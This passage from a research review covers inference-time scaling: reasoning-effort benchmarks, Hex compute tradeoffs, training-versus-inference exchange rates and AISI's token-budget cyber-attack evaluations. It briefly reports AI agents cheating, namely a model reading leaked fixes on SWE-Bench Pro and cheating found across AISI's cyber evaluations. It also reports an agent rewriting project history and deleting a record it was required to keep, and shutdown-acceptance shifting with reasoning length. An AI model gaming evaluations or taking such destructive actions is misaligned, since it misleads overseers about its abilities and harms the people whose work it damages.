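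They also found that models kept their high accuracy with longer reasoning on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM8K. They built their own tasks because existing ones did not show the effect. Accuracy did fall on those tasks, especially for Opus 4, but the results are weak evidence of how common such tasks are.

Longer reasoning can also change a model's answers to questions that don't test skill. As the reasoning budget rose, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy. A safety test at one reasoning length may therefore miss behaviour that appears at another.

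### Effort settings in newer models

Sun and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 on four benchmarks. They ran each AIME problem ten times per setting and each GPQA question four times. The other two benchmarks test agents, and the team ran each of those tasks only once per setting. They used Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, which an agent carries out by typing commands, and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. The table gives some of the scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

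| Score (%) by effort | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, GPT-5.6-luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol | 65.9 | 61.4 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.3 |
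| SWE-Bench Pro with the leak closed, GPT-5.6-sol | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

Scores mostly rise with reasoning effort, but models also fail some tasks at higher settings that they solve at lower ones. On Terminal-Bench, this happened to all eight models between their lowest and highest settings. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra high, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

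Chance could explain these reversals. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 40 tasks at both settings, it will on average solve 6.4 of them only at the lower setting and another 6.4 only at the higher one. A split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur by chance more than half the time. In a separate check with four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found that such reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance, so they do not treat them as proof that more effort made particular tasks harder. The reversals still matter to a user who gets only one run.

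The last two rows of the table are more worrying for fitting a scaling law. The original SWE-Bench Pro includes the project's history, which can contain the real fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high. Its score rose 16 points between those settings, but after the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both. Other models still improved with more effort, such as Kimi K3, which went from 54.5% at low to 70.5% at maximum. However, there were only 44 tasks, so each one changes a score by more than two points.

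The effort setting changes what an agent does as well as how long it reasons. At higher settings the agents checked their own work more, including on tasks they failed. In one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, rewrote a project's history at maximum effort, which deleted a record the task required it to keep. Its lower-effort run passed. The benchmarks also penalise long runs. Terminal-Bench has time limits, and a SWE-Bench Pro repair that cost more than $5 counted as a failure even if it worked. Some of the drops in score at high effort may come from these limits rather than from worse reasoning.

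On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Switching reasoning off could also raise the cost. On the tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the run without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. These results, like those for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, show that effort is a poor substitute for compute on a chart's horizontal axis.

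Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if the answer fails a reliable check. This matched or beat always using the highest effort for every model and benchmark, with median savings of 25% on AIME and 42% on GPQA. Part of the accuracy gain must come from the second attempt, which the runs that always used the highest effort did not get.

Three other benchmarks from late 2026 include newer models. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on large companies' data, found that the GPT-6 and Claude models scored higher with each increase in effort. Going from high to extra high added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. Some other models' scores dipped as effort increased. Qwen 3.8 Max, for example, scored 21.1, 26.3 and 24.4 at successive settings. Each dip was under two points and within the margin of error, so *Argo-Bench* does not attribute them to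 effort. Qwen also accounted for all 65 runs that filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Longer reasoning fills that window sooner, which is one practical reason scores might stop rising with effort.

*CaveBench* (2026) tests reasoning about physical mechanisms from images. Going from low to high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% on 200 questions, but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on loads that show up as patterns of light in a stressed material. Each mechanism had only ten questions, so that fall is a difference of two questions.

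*SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment in agents that run experiments, has the best design of the three. After a small pilot, its researchers registered their test of reasoning effort before running any of the held-out tasks at other settings. On 38 tasks that they class as "physics-wrong", the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models did not, and Qwen3.8 wrote long reasoning but still did poorly. However, the registered test only compared settings and did not forecast results from a fitted curve.

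### Beyond the compute used in training

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) proposes that there are two kinds of scaling, which differ in whether a model keeps improving when it uses more compute on a task than it did during training. If reinforcement learning never let a model reason for more than 100,000 tokens, the older kind of scaling would improve its performance only up to that length, while the newer kind would keep improving it at a million tokens or more. Tillman calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation. The idea applies to any learned way of using compute, including the number of cooperating agents or the number of loops in a looped model.

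The boundary should be defined so that one enormous training task does not move it. Tillman sets it at the amount of compute N for which tasks that each used N or less account for 99% of the total training compute. In Tillman's example, ordinary tasks use 10^17 operations each and a single outlier uses 10^21. The outlier uses as much compute as 10,000 ordinary tasks, so it still sets the boundary unless the training run includes at least about a million ordinary tasks.

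Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model trained with N = 100,000 tokens improves up to two million, its ceiling is 20. The slope compares the gains beyond N with those that the earlier curve predicts. Fit a function f to the scores below N, extend it to a larger budget C, and find the p for which

score at C = f(N) + p·(f(C) − f(N))

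A slope of 1 means the old trend continues, and a slope of 0 means extra compute adds nothing. Tillman expects the slope to decrease far beyond N.

The slope depends on the choice of f. Take the four invented curves from the first section, which all give 50% at N = 1 million tokens, and suppose the model scores 60% at ten million. The log-linear curve predicted 65%, so the slope is 10/15, or 0.67. The power law predicted 61%, for a slope of 0.91, and the S-curve 67%, for a slope of 0.59. The curve with a ceiling predicted only 55%, for a slope of 2. The same score could therefore count as weak extrapolation or as better than the trend, and the data below N may not show which description is right.

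Tillman's evidence is the recent history of reasoning models. He regards early ones such as o1 and R1 as limited to their training range, and believes developers began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Mathematics and cybersecurity are the likely ones, because a model can recognise partial progress there. If Tillman is right, testing for dangerous capabilities becomes much harder, since a model with a large budget could do things it never did in training.

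This account fits the difference between older and newer models, but outsiders can hardly test it because developers don't publish how much compute each task used in training. A flattening curve could mean that the model has passed its training range, filled its context window or solved every problem within its reach. A rising curve is also ambiguous, because the model may have trained on even longer attempts. Tests of agents may also run out of money while the curve is still rising. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that the score is then only a lower bound.

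Open projects could provide better evidence. Muennighoff and colleagues released their training data, so anyone can check how long the reasoning in their 1,000 examples was. For the leading commercial models, only the developers can currently measure a ceiling or a slope.

### Do falls in accuracy refute a law?

One argument for counting these failures against a scaling law is that they occur well inside the normal range. Counting an apple and an orange is not an extreme task, and Opus 4 got worse within a few thousand tokens, far below the budgets that people now use. The failures also aren't confined to particular tasks, since high effort helped Sol and hurt Gemini on the same questions. Sun and colleagues also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of agents in which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs. A law makes no predictions if its defenders can exclude each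 failure after seeing it.

Defenders of a scaling law can reply that every useful law holds only under certain conditions. The Chinchilla law, for example, fails when developers train a model on the same text too many times. METR likewise expects returns to spending to take different forms in different domains. A law about average scores can also hold even if scores fall on some individual tasks, particularly if many of those drops are due to chance. Gema and colleagues also had to design special tasks to produce their clearest drops in performance.

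A single formula can produce both rises and falls in accuracy. Suppose that each extra round of reasoning corrects 10% of a model's wrong answers and makes 2% of its right ones wrong. Its score moves towards 10/(10 + 2), or 83%, wherever it starts. A model that starts at 50% reaches 66% after five rounds and 81% after twenty. A model that starts at 99%, as Opus 4 roughly did on the counting task, falls to 92% after five rounds and 85% after twenty. Real models may not behave this simply, but an experimenter could measure the two rates on a few short runs and use them to forecast longer ones.

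The falls refute the broad claim that a model gets better at every task when it reasons for longer. A narrower law could still hold, provided that its supporters say in advance which models and tasks it covers. None of these studies gives a rule for deciding that. Before running *CaveBench*, nobody had a way to predict that more effort would raise Sol's correct answers from four to ten on pendulums but lower them from seven to five on stressed materials.

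## Trading training compute for inference compute

The experiments described so far measure what extra inference compute adds to a trained model. Developers can also ask how much training compute it could replace. If the two kinds of compute trade at a stable rate, the scaling laws for training, which researchers have tested far more thoroughly, would help predict what a model can do with a large inference budget. Forethought assumes such a rate in its rule of thumb that ten times the inference compute is worth about five times the training compute. The rule draws on a 2021 study of a board game and a 2023 estimate covering several techniques.

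### Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play the board game Hex using AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to explore possible continuations. A larger search takes more compute and usually finds better moves. Jones could change the size of the search after training, and so vary inference compute separately from training compute.

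The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against each other in about 700 million games. The results gave each snapshot an Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Jones set perfect play at zero and fitted this formula to the best rating at each level of training compute:

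Elo = 510·log₁₀(C) − 430·b − 4,400

Here C is the training compute in operations and b is the width of the board. The formula applies to ratings between that of random play and zero. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 500 points, which multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 18. A player with twice its opponent's training compute wins about 70% of the time, which Jones rounds to two games in three. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. On the 9×9 board, perfect play takes about 1.6 × 10^16 operations.

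For these ratings, every search covered 64 nodes, or positions in the tree. Jones then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 node to 512, and each snapshot's rating followed an S-curve as the search grew. A player with ten times the training compute of another needed only about a fifteenth of the search compute to match its strength. This trade-off held until the search reached the minimum of a single node.

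Jones had expected improving play to take much less inference compute than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position.

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, Epoch AI, 2023) repeated and extended the experiment, and found that the amount of search needed to replace training depends on how well the program plays. For weak players, saving one order of magnitude of training compute took a little over 1.6 orders of magnitude of search compute. Near perfect play, 1.1 orders of magnitude of search could replace 1.6 of training. Larger networks could not get past about −500 Elo without more search, and at perfect play the tradeoff disappeared. Jones's factor of 15 therefore fits the middle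 of the range well but the top poorly.

### Why a board game suits such a law

The program MoHex plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so perfect play sets the same zero point for ratings in every experiment. Elo also avoids the compression that affects exam scores near 0% and 100%, because it measures the logarithm of the odds of winning. Every game on a given board is the same task, so the curve can't come from a mixture of easy and hard questions, as it can on AIME.

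Board size is a measure of difficulty that the experimenter controls, which exams lack. Jones fitted the formula to small boards only and used it to predict the results on larger ones accurately. The prediction error fell roughly exponentially as Jones added more small boards to the fit. All the training took only about 500 hours on a consumer graphics card, which made it easy to collect a lot of data.

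Ratings can mislead if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To check for this, Jones also rated every snapshot against a single top player. The curves were noisier but had the same form, with a slope of 600 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 510.

Other researchers have extended parts of the result. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a smoothly bending formula to part of the search curve of one of Jones's networks and accurately extrapolated the rest. That was a backtest on published data, but it is one of the few successful extrapolations of an inference curve for a single trained model.

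### Small language models against larger ones

Language models have no equivalent of perfect play, so researchers have compared models of different sizes on exams. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 problems from MATH. The researchers trained the model to revise its own answers, and trained a verifier to score each step of a solution. They sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and chose the best use of compute for each group. Easy problems gained most from repeated revision, and harder ones from a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing by group matched the usual method, picking the best of many independent attempts, with as little as a quarter of the compute, although the comparison leaves out the compute used to sort the problems.

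They then compared this model with one about 14 times as large that answered each problem once. A larger model costs more both to train and to run, so how much extra inference the smaller one can afford depends on how much people will use it. Let M be the ratio of the models' sizes and R the number of tokens the model will write over its lifetime for each token of training text. With equal total compute, the smaller model can multiply its inference compute by

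M + 3(M − 1)/R

For M = 14, the three values of R that Snell's team tested give these factors:

| Tokens written per training token (R) | 0.16 | 0.79 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inference for the smaller model | 258 times | 63 times | 16 times |

On easy and medium problems, the smaller model with extra inference generally outperformed the larger model giving a single answer. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little and the larger model did better. Heavy use also favoured the larger model, and at R = 22 the smaller one kept its advantage mainly on easy problems. Snell and colleagues conclude that training and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

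We would expect the effect of difficulty from the repeated-sampling results, since the small model almost never solves the hardest problems. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly. In that model, when the verifier is good and the task is easy, more inference is a better use of compute than more training, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

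The comparison favored the small model by giving the larger model no extra inference compute. But it understates what inference compute can do now, because methods for using it have improved greatly since 2024.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, let models of every size make many attempts. They tested Pythia models on GSM8K and chose answers by a vote weighted by a verifier's scores. At small budgets, many attempts by a small model gave the fewest errors. The small models then reached their plateaus, and larger ones overtook them. The team fitted a formula for the best model size N at an inference budget of C operations per question:

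log₁₀(C) = 1.19·log₁₀(N) + 2.03

By this formula, someone with ten times the budget should use a model 6.9 times as large and generate about 1.4 times as many tokens. The formula is a rule for choosing a model and doesn't predict the score.

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues compared two mathematics models, Llemma 7B and Llemma 34B, on MATH. They also introduced a tree search that gives promising partial solutions more continuations. They report that the smaller model needs about half as much compute for the same accuracy. However, their published totals match the compute of the generating model alone, at about 280 tokens per sampled solution. A 34-billion-parameter verifier also scored the solutions in every run. The last column of this table adds the verifier's compute, assuming it reads each generated token once.

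| Model and method | Solutions | Accuracy | Published operations | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, independent attempts | 256 | 45.5% | 1.0 × 10^15 | 5.9 × 10^15 |
| 7B, tree search | 32 | 46.8% | 1.5 × 10^14 | 8.7 × 10^14 |
| 34B, independent attempts | 64 | 46.7% | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.4 × 10^15 |
| 34B, tree search | 32 | 49.2% | 7.1 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^15 |

The tree search still looks good after this correction, but the case for the smaller model looks much weaker, because the 34B model now scores higher with independent attempts while using less than half the compute.

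Wu's team found that tree search helped most on the harder problems. This need not contradict Snell's result, because Wu's team compared two ways of using the same model and used MATH's own difficulty labels, under which a "hard" problem may still be well within a model's reach.

### The estimate of one to two orders of magnitude

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that developers could cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for each inference. They expected this tradeoff to hold for most language tasks that don't depend on particular facts or very specific skills.

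They reached the figure by examining one technique at a time. For most techniques, they fitted a formula for performance as a function of training and inference compute, then drew curves of equal performance. They measured how far they could move along a curve before the marginal exchange rate became worse than six to one. The table gives the largest trades they found, in orders of magnitude.

| Technique | Training | Inference | Source of the data |
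|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 1.2 | 0.7 | Chinchilla formula |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | Hex |
| Pruning (removing unimportant parameters) | about 1 | about 1 | Image models |
| Many attempts, ten submissions | 1 | 1.45 | AlphaCode |
| Many attempts, unlimited submissions | 2 to 4 | 3 to 6 | AlphaCode, extrapolated |

They also considered step-by-step reasoning, now the most important technique, but found too little data to fit a curve, so it contributed almost nothing to the headline estimate. That estimate is a judgment based on games, image models and programming contests, made before reasoning models existed.

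The first two techniques in the table show why such trades have limits. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with half of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters needs about 30% more training compute to reach the same loss, and a model a fifth of Chinchilla's size needs about 20 times as much. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of training text would be enough, because the loss from limited size alone exceeds the target. In Hex, the limit is set by inference instead, since the search can't be smaller than one node.

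The largest trades, which use five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute to save three to four orders of magnitude of training compute, apply only where answers are easy to check and failed attempts carry no penalty. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in these trades because they had extrapolated the AlphaCode curve to twice the range of the data, and similar results for Minerva, a mathematics model, levelled off. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* likewise limits the trade to a certain range, often a few orders of magnitude.

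Even a good exchange rate may not save money, because a developer pays for training once and for inference on every task. Suppose a model takes 10^24 operations to train and 10^16 to answer a question. Cutting training compute by a factor of ten saves 9 × 10^23 operations. If each answer then takes 10 times as much compute, the saving is gone after 10 million questions, and if it takes 100 times as much, after about 900,000.

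Developers of widely used models have therefore usually overtrained them, which means training a small model on far more text than Chinchilla recommends. For example, Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or 286 per parameter, about 14 times Chinchilla's ratio.

### Formulas that join training and inference

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how developers should train a model if they know that users will run it many times per question. Their first formula adds a term for the number of attempts, k, to the Chinchilla law:

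L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

Here L is the average negative logarithm of pass@k on a set of tasks. For a model with N parameters, k attempts take 2Nk operations per token of the answer, so the same inference budget allows more attempts with a smaller model. A budget of 2 billion operations per token allows 27 attempts with a 37-million-parameter model, but only one with a 901-million-parameter model. A second formula predicts pass@k directly by letting the spread of difficulty across questions change as the model improves.

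The team fitted both formulas to 85 models and used them to predict the results of 21 overtrained models. The average error was 2.8% for the first formula and 8.4% for the second, and both tended to predict slightly better results than the models achieved. The best overtrained model beat the best conventionally trained one on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the overtrained model scored 49.9% and the conventionally trained one scored 27.3%.

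These results support the direction of the advice more strongly than its size. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and were trained with at most 2.56 × 10^19 operations, but the paper extends its recommendations to 10^25 operations, about 400,000 times as much. The first formula also gives every model the same exponent g, although the exponent for repeated attempts rose with model size in the Pythia data. In Levi's equations, training also raises that exponent, so extra training helps more than a formula with a fixed exponent would predict.

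*Parcae* uses inference compute in a different way. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, built looped models, in which the text passes through a middle block of layers several times before the model predicts the next token. Each extra loop adds compute without adding parameters or tokens. They trained models with an average of 2 to 12 loops and tested them with up to 24. For a model trained on D tokens with an average of m loops and tested with T, the loss followed

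L = E + X/N(m)^x + Y/D^y + Z·e^(−zT/m)

where N(m) is the number of parameters the model would have if each loop were a separate set of layers. The first three terms are a training law, and they set a floor. The last term is the extra loss from using too few loops, and it shrinks exponentially as T grows.

The team compared this exponential with three kinds of power law. They fitted each form to results from tests with no more loops than in training, then used it to predict results with more loops. The exponential's error was about a seventh of the next best form's and less than a hundredth of the error of a power law without a floor.

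Prairie and colleagues then predicted the loss of 140-million- and 370-million-parameter models outside the fitted set, with average errors of 0.85% to 1.31%. The effect of inference is also small. The 140-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.28 with one loop, 2.97 with four and 2.95 with eight, so an error of 1%, or about 0.03, is larger than the gain from four loops to eight. Most of the error came from the predicted floor. When the researchers used the measured loss at the training depth as the floor instead, the error fell to between 0.10% and 0.17%, so the formula describes the inference part of the curve very well.

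It also reports that performance levelled off as the number of loops at inference neared the number used in training, at every model size up to 1.3 billion parameters. In Tillman's terms, these models show almost no compute extrapolation.

### Loss on small models and success on tasks

The *Parcae* formula predicts loss, and even within the same study loss was an unreliable guide to other tests. Prairie's team trained looped and unlooped models with the same number of parameters and the same training compute. The looped models had a lower loss at each budget. These are the scores of the 140-million-parameter models on Core, a combined measure over many language benchmarks:

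| Training compute (10^18 operations) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With loops | 7.6 | 9.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 14.6 | 16.2 |
| Without loops | 7.9 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 13.0 | 15.0 |

At three of the six budgets, the model with the lower loss had the lower score. The looped models' score also fell between the third and fourth budgets, although compute doubled. Repeated evaluations of the same model varied by only about 0.3 points, so evaluation noise does not explain the reversals.

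Small models also fail at most of the tasks people care about. In the experiments of Roberts and colleagues, the best overtrained model solved 1.2% of the questions on SciQ and 0.14% on ARC-Easy, both sets of school science questions. We can learn little from scores this low about how training compute trades against inference compute in a capable model, even if a score doubles from 0.07% to 0.14%. Fine-tuning raised the best SciQ score to 66.8% but the best ARC-Easy score to only 8.2%. These figures also assume a perfect verifier.

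On a long task, an agent has to notice its own mistakes and recover from them over many steps, and its errors change what it reads next. A formula fitted to next-token loss on existing text doesn't account for this difficulty, because that loss doesn't measure it.

### An estimate from public benchmark data

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped public benchmark results from much larger models by training compute and number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. The paper concludes that offsetting a reduction of one order of magnitude in training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson.

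The main example comes from GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, models in the group at 10^25 training operations needed 111,300 tokens, while those in the group at 10^24 needed 1.6 million, or 14.4 times as many. That is a difference of 1.16 orders of magnitude, although the text gives 1.4 orders of magnitude.

Tokens are also the wrong unit for this comparison, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. If both groups of models followed the Chinchilla recommendation, the ones trained with less compute would have about a third as many parameters. Leaving out attention, their 14.4 times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as much compute (0.66 orders of magnitude), which is a smaller factor than the reduction in training compute.

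A more basic problem is that the points on each curve come from different models. The models that write a million tokens differ from those that write 100,000 in age, training methods and developer, so the curve doesn't show what would happen if one model wrote ten times as much. For the same reason, the plateau that Ruiloba Portilla finds in every period may mean either that extra tokens stop helping or that the models that write the most are not the best ones. The same doubt applies to *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), which also reports that accuracy levels off, based on 19 models that each answered once.

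One part of the analysis does vary each model's budget, comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort. The larger model, which took about nine times as much training compute, scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much per extra token as the smaller one, but on tau2-bench, a test of agents, the smaller one gained more. This is good evidence that the gain from extra tokens depends on the task. It is weak evidence about the shape of any curve relating score to tokens, because there are only three points per model.

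Ruiloba Portilla argues that the results slightly weaken the worry that a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^27. The exchange rate between training and inference compute doesn't support that argument. If 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace one order of training compute, running the 10^24 model with 10,000 times the inference compute would make it perform like a model trained with 10^26.9 operations. If 1.16 orders are enough, it would perform like one trained with 10^27.4. The argument therefore depends entirely on the plateau, which comes from comparing different models.

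### How the results do on the six tests

Three of these studies come close enough to the standard set by training laws to be worth checking in detail.

| Test | Jones | Roberts and colleagues | Prairie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantity | Yes, Elo relative to perfect play | Yes, pass@k on eight tasks | Yes, loss on held-out text |
| Stated formula, with alternatives | Yes for training, only a rate for search | Yes, two formulas | Yes, four forms |
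| Thousandfold range | Yes for training, 512-fold for search | Yes for training, much less for attempts | No, at most 24 loops |
| Forecasts outside the fit | Larger boards, not registered in advance | 21 overtrained models, not registered in advance | Held-out models and more loops, not registered in advance |
| Independent replication | Partly, with a rate that varies | None reported | None reported |
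| Known limits | Perfect play and one-node searches | Largely unknown | Plateau near the training depth |

Snell's and Wu's experiments and Ruiloba Portilla's analysis give no equation that predicts a score from inference compute, so they can't pass the tests for a formula or a forecast. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted equations but did not test the resulting exchange rates on new models. Jones's results come closest to a law for trading training compute for inference compute, but they concern a game that a program can learn to play perfectly on a 9×9 board in under three hours on one graphics card.

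## Token-budget experiments at the UK AI Security Institute

Jones varied how much a trained Hex program searched while holding everything else fixed. In 2026 AISI did much the same with commercial language models working as agents. It gave them far more tokens than usual and recorded how their scores changed as they used more of the tokens. AISI published the results in stages, and some later ones weaken the earlier ones.

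### Cyber tasks with up to 50 million tokens

Evaluators usually cap an agent's tokens, steps or spending to keep tests affordable. For a long time the cap hardly affected scores, because agents got stuck early and a larger budget mostly increased the cost. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the earlier record of a run to fit the model's context window.

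When the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million, the models solved an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks. AISI later described the suite as having 71 tasks, so 8% is about six tasks. The average success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget, a log-linear relationship. Newer models gained more than older ones. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

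AISI gives no fitted slope, but it illustrates the trend with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. On a log-linear curve through those points, the success rate rises 5.4 percentage points each time the token budget doubles and would reach 53% at a billion tokens. An S-curve through the same points would reach 75%. At 10 million tokens, the two curves are only about four points apart. AISI says its samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to estimate success rates precisely, so it may not be able to tell these curves apart.

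Cheating could also steepen the curves if models cheat more in longer runs. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sun and colleagues found that one model read the leaked fixes far more often at higher effort.

### A single attack with 32 steps

AISI has also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must complete one long attack. *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) tested seven models on two ranges and reported log-linear gains from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. The better-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

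In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps within 100 million tokens, and all 32 in three of its ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's average was still rising at the token limit, and AISI expected it to keep rising with more tokens. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports about 22 steps for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also with no plateau.

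These curves are based on few runs. For three of the models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five from there to 100 million, so the averages at the two budgets don't come from the same set of runs.

The range is also a single task with sequential steps, so an agent that can't get past one step can't score on the later ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The shape of the curve therefore depends on where the designers put the hard steps, much as a coverage curve depends on the mix of problems.

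### The same method on seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, applied the method to other kinds of work. Their main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic's Claude Opus line and three from OpenAI's GPT-5 line. It covered five benchmarks:

- FrontierMath, 12 expert-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.
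- Humanity's Last Exam, 100 expert questions from many disciplines, without the multiple-choice ones.
- Terminal-Bench, 86 command-line tasks.
- SWE-Bench Pro, 100 software repairs.
- HealthBench, 100 difficult medical conversations, which a model grades against criteria written by doctors.

They also reused AISI's data from the 71 cyber tasks (ten models) and from The Last Ones (five models), which brought the total to seven benchmarks and 12 models.

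In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at each task, almost 24,000 attempts in all. In five of the ten, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer. On HealthBench, it was told its score instead. In the other five, it was told only that its answer had been saved. Either way, it could submit up to 999 times, and after each submission it was prompted to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary.

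The token budget includes the record that the agent rereads at every call. If an average call reads 100,000 tokens, a budget of 10 million tokens allows only about 100 calls. McFadyen and colleagues also limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call, so larger budgets allowed more calls but not longer reasoning within a call.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues worked out the largest budget that published tests typically allow, then measured how much the models gained beyond it. The table gives the average gain and its spread across models. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

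| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

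The FrontierMath gain is the least certain because it rests on only 12 problems, each worth more than eight points, and the newer models may have seen these public problems in training. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is probably somewhat too high because the experiment used a tighter limit than the published one. Both were 64,000 tokens, but the experiment counted all tokens, while the published limit covers only those a model writes.

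The gain on Terminal-Bench looks small mainly because the tested budget was only 37% larger than the usual one. The models gained more per tenfold increase in budget on Terminal-Bench than on Humanity's Last Exam, though a slope measured over so short a range is very uncertain. On HealthBench, a budget 600 times the usual one barely raised scores.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This seems to contradict the figures above mostly because the summary measures from a lower starting point. Terminal-Bench sets a separate time limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into about 1 million to 7.3 million tokens and measured the gain from the top of that range,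 while the summary started near the bottom. For SWE-Bench Pro, the summary's whole range lies below the usual maximum of 16 million tokens.

The 25% increase for software is probably also relative. The same sentence gives about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, and FrontierMath rose from about 51% to 62.5% over that range, a gain of 12 percentage points, or 23% in relative terms. If the software figure is relative, the average software score rose from about 53% to 66%, or 13 points.

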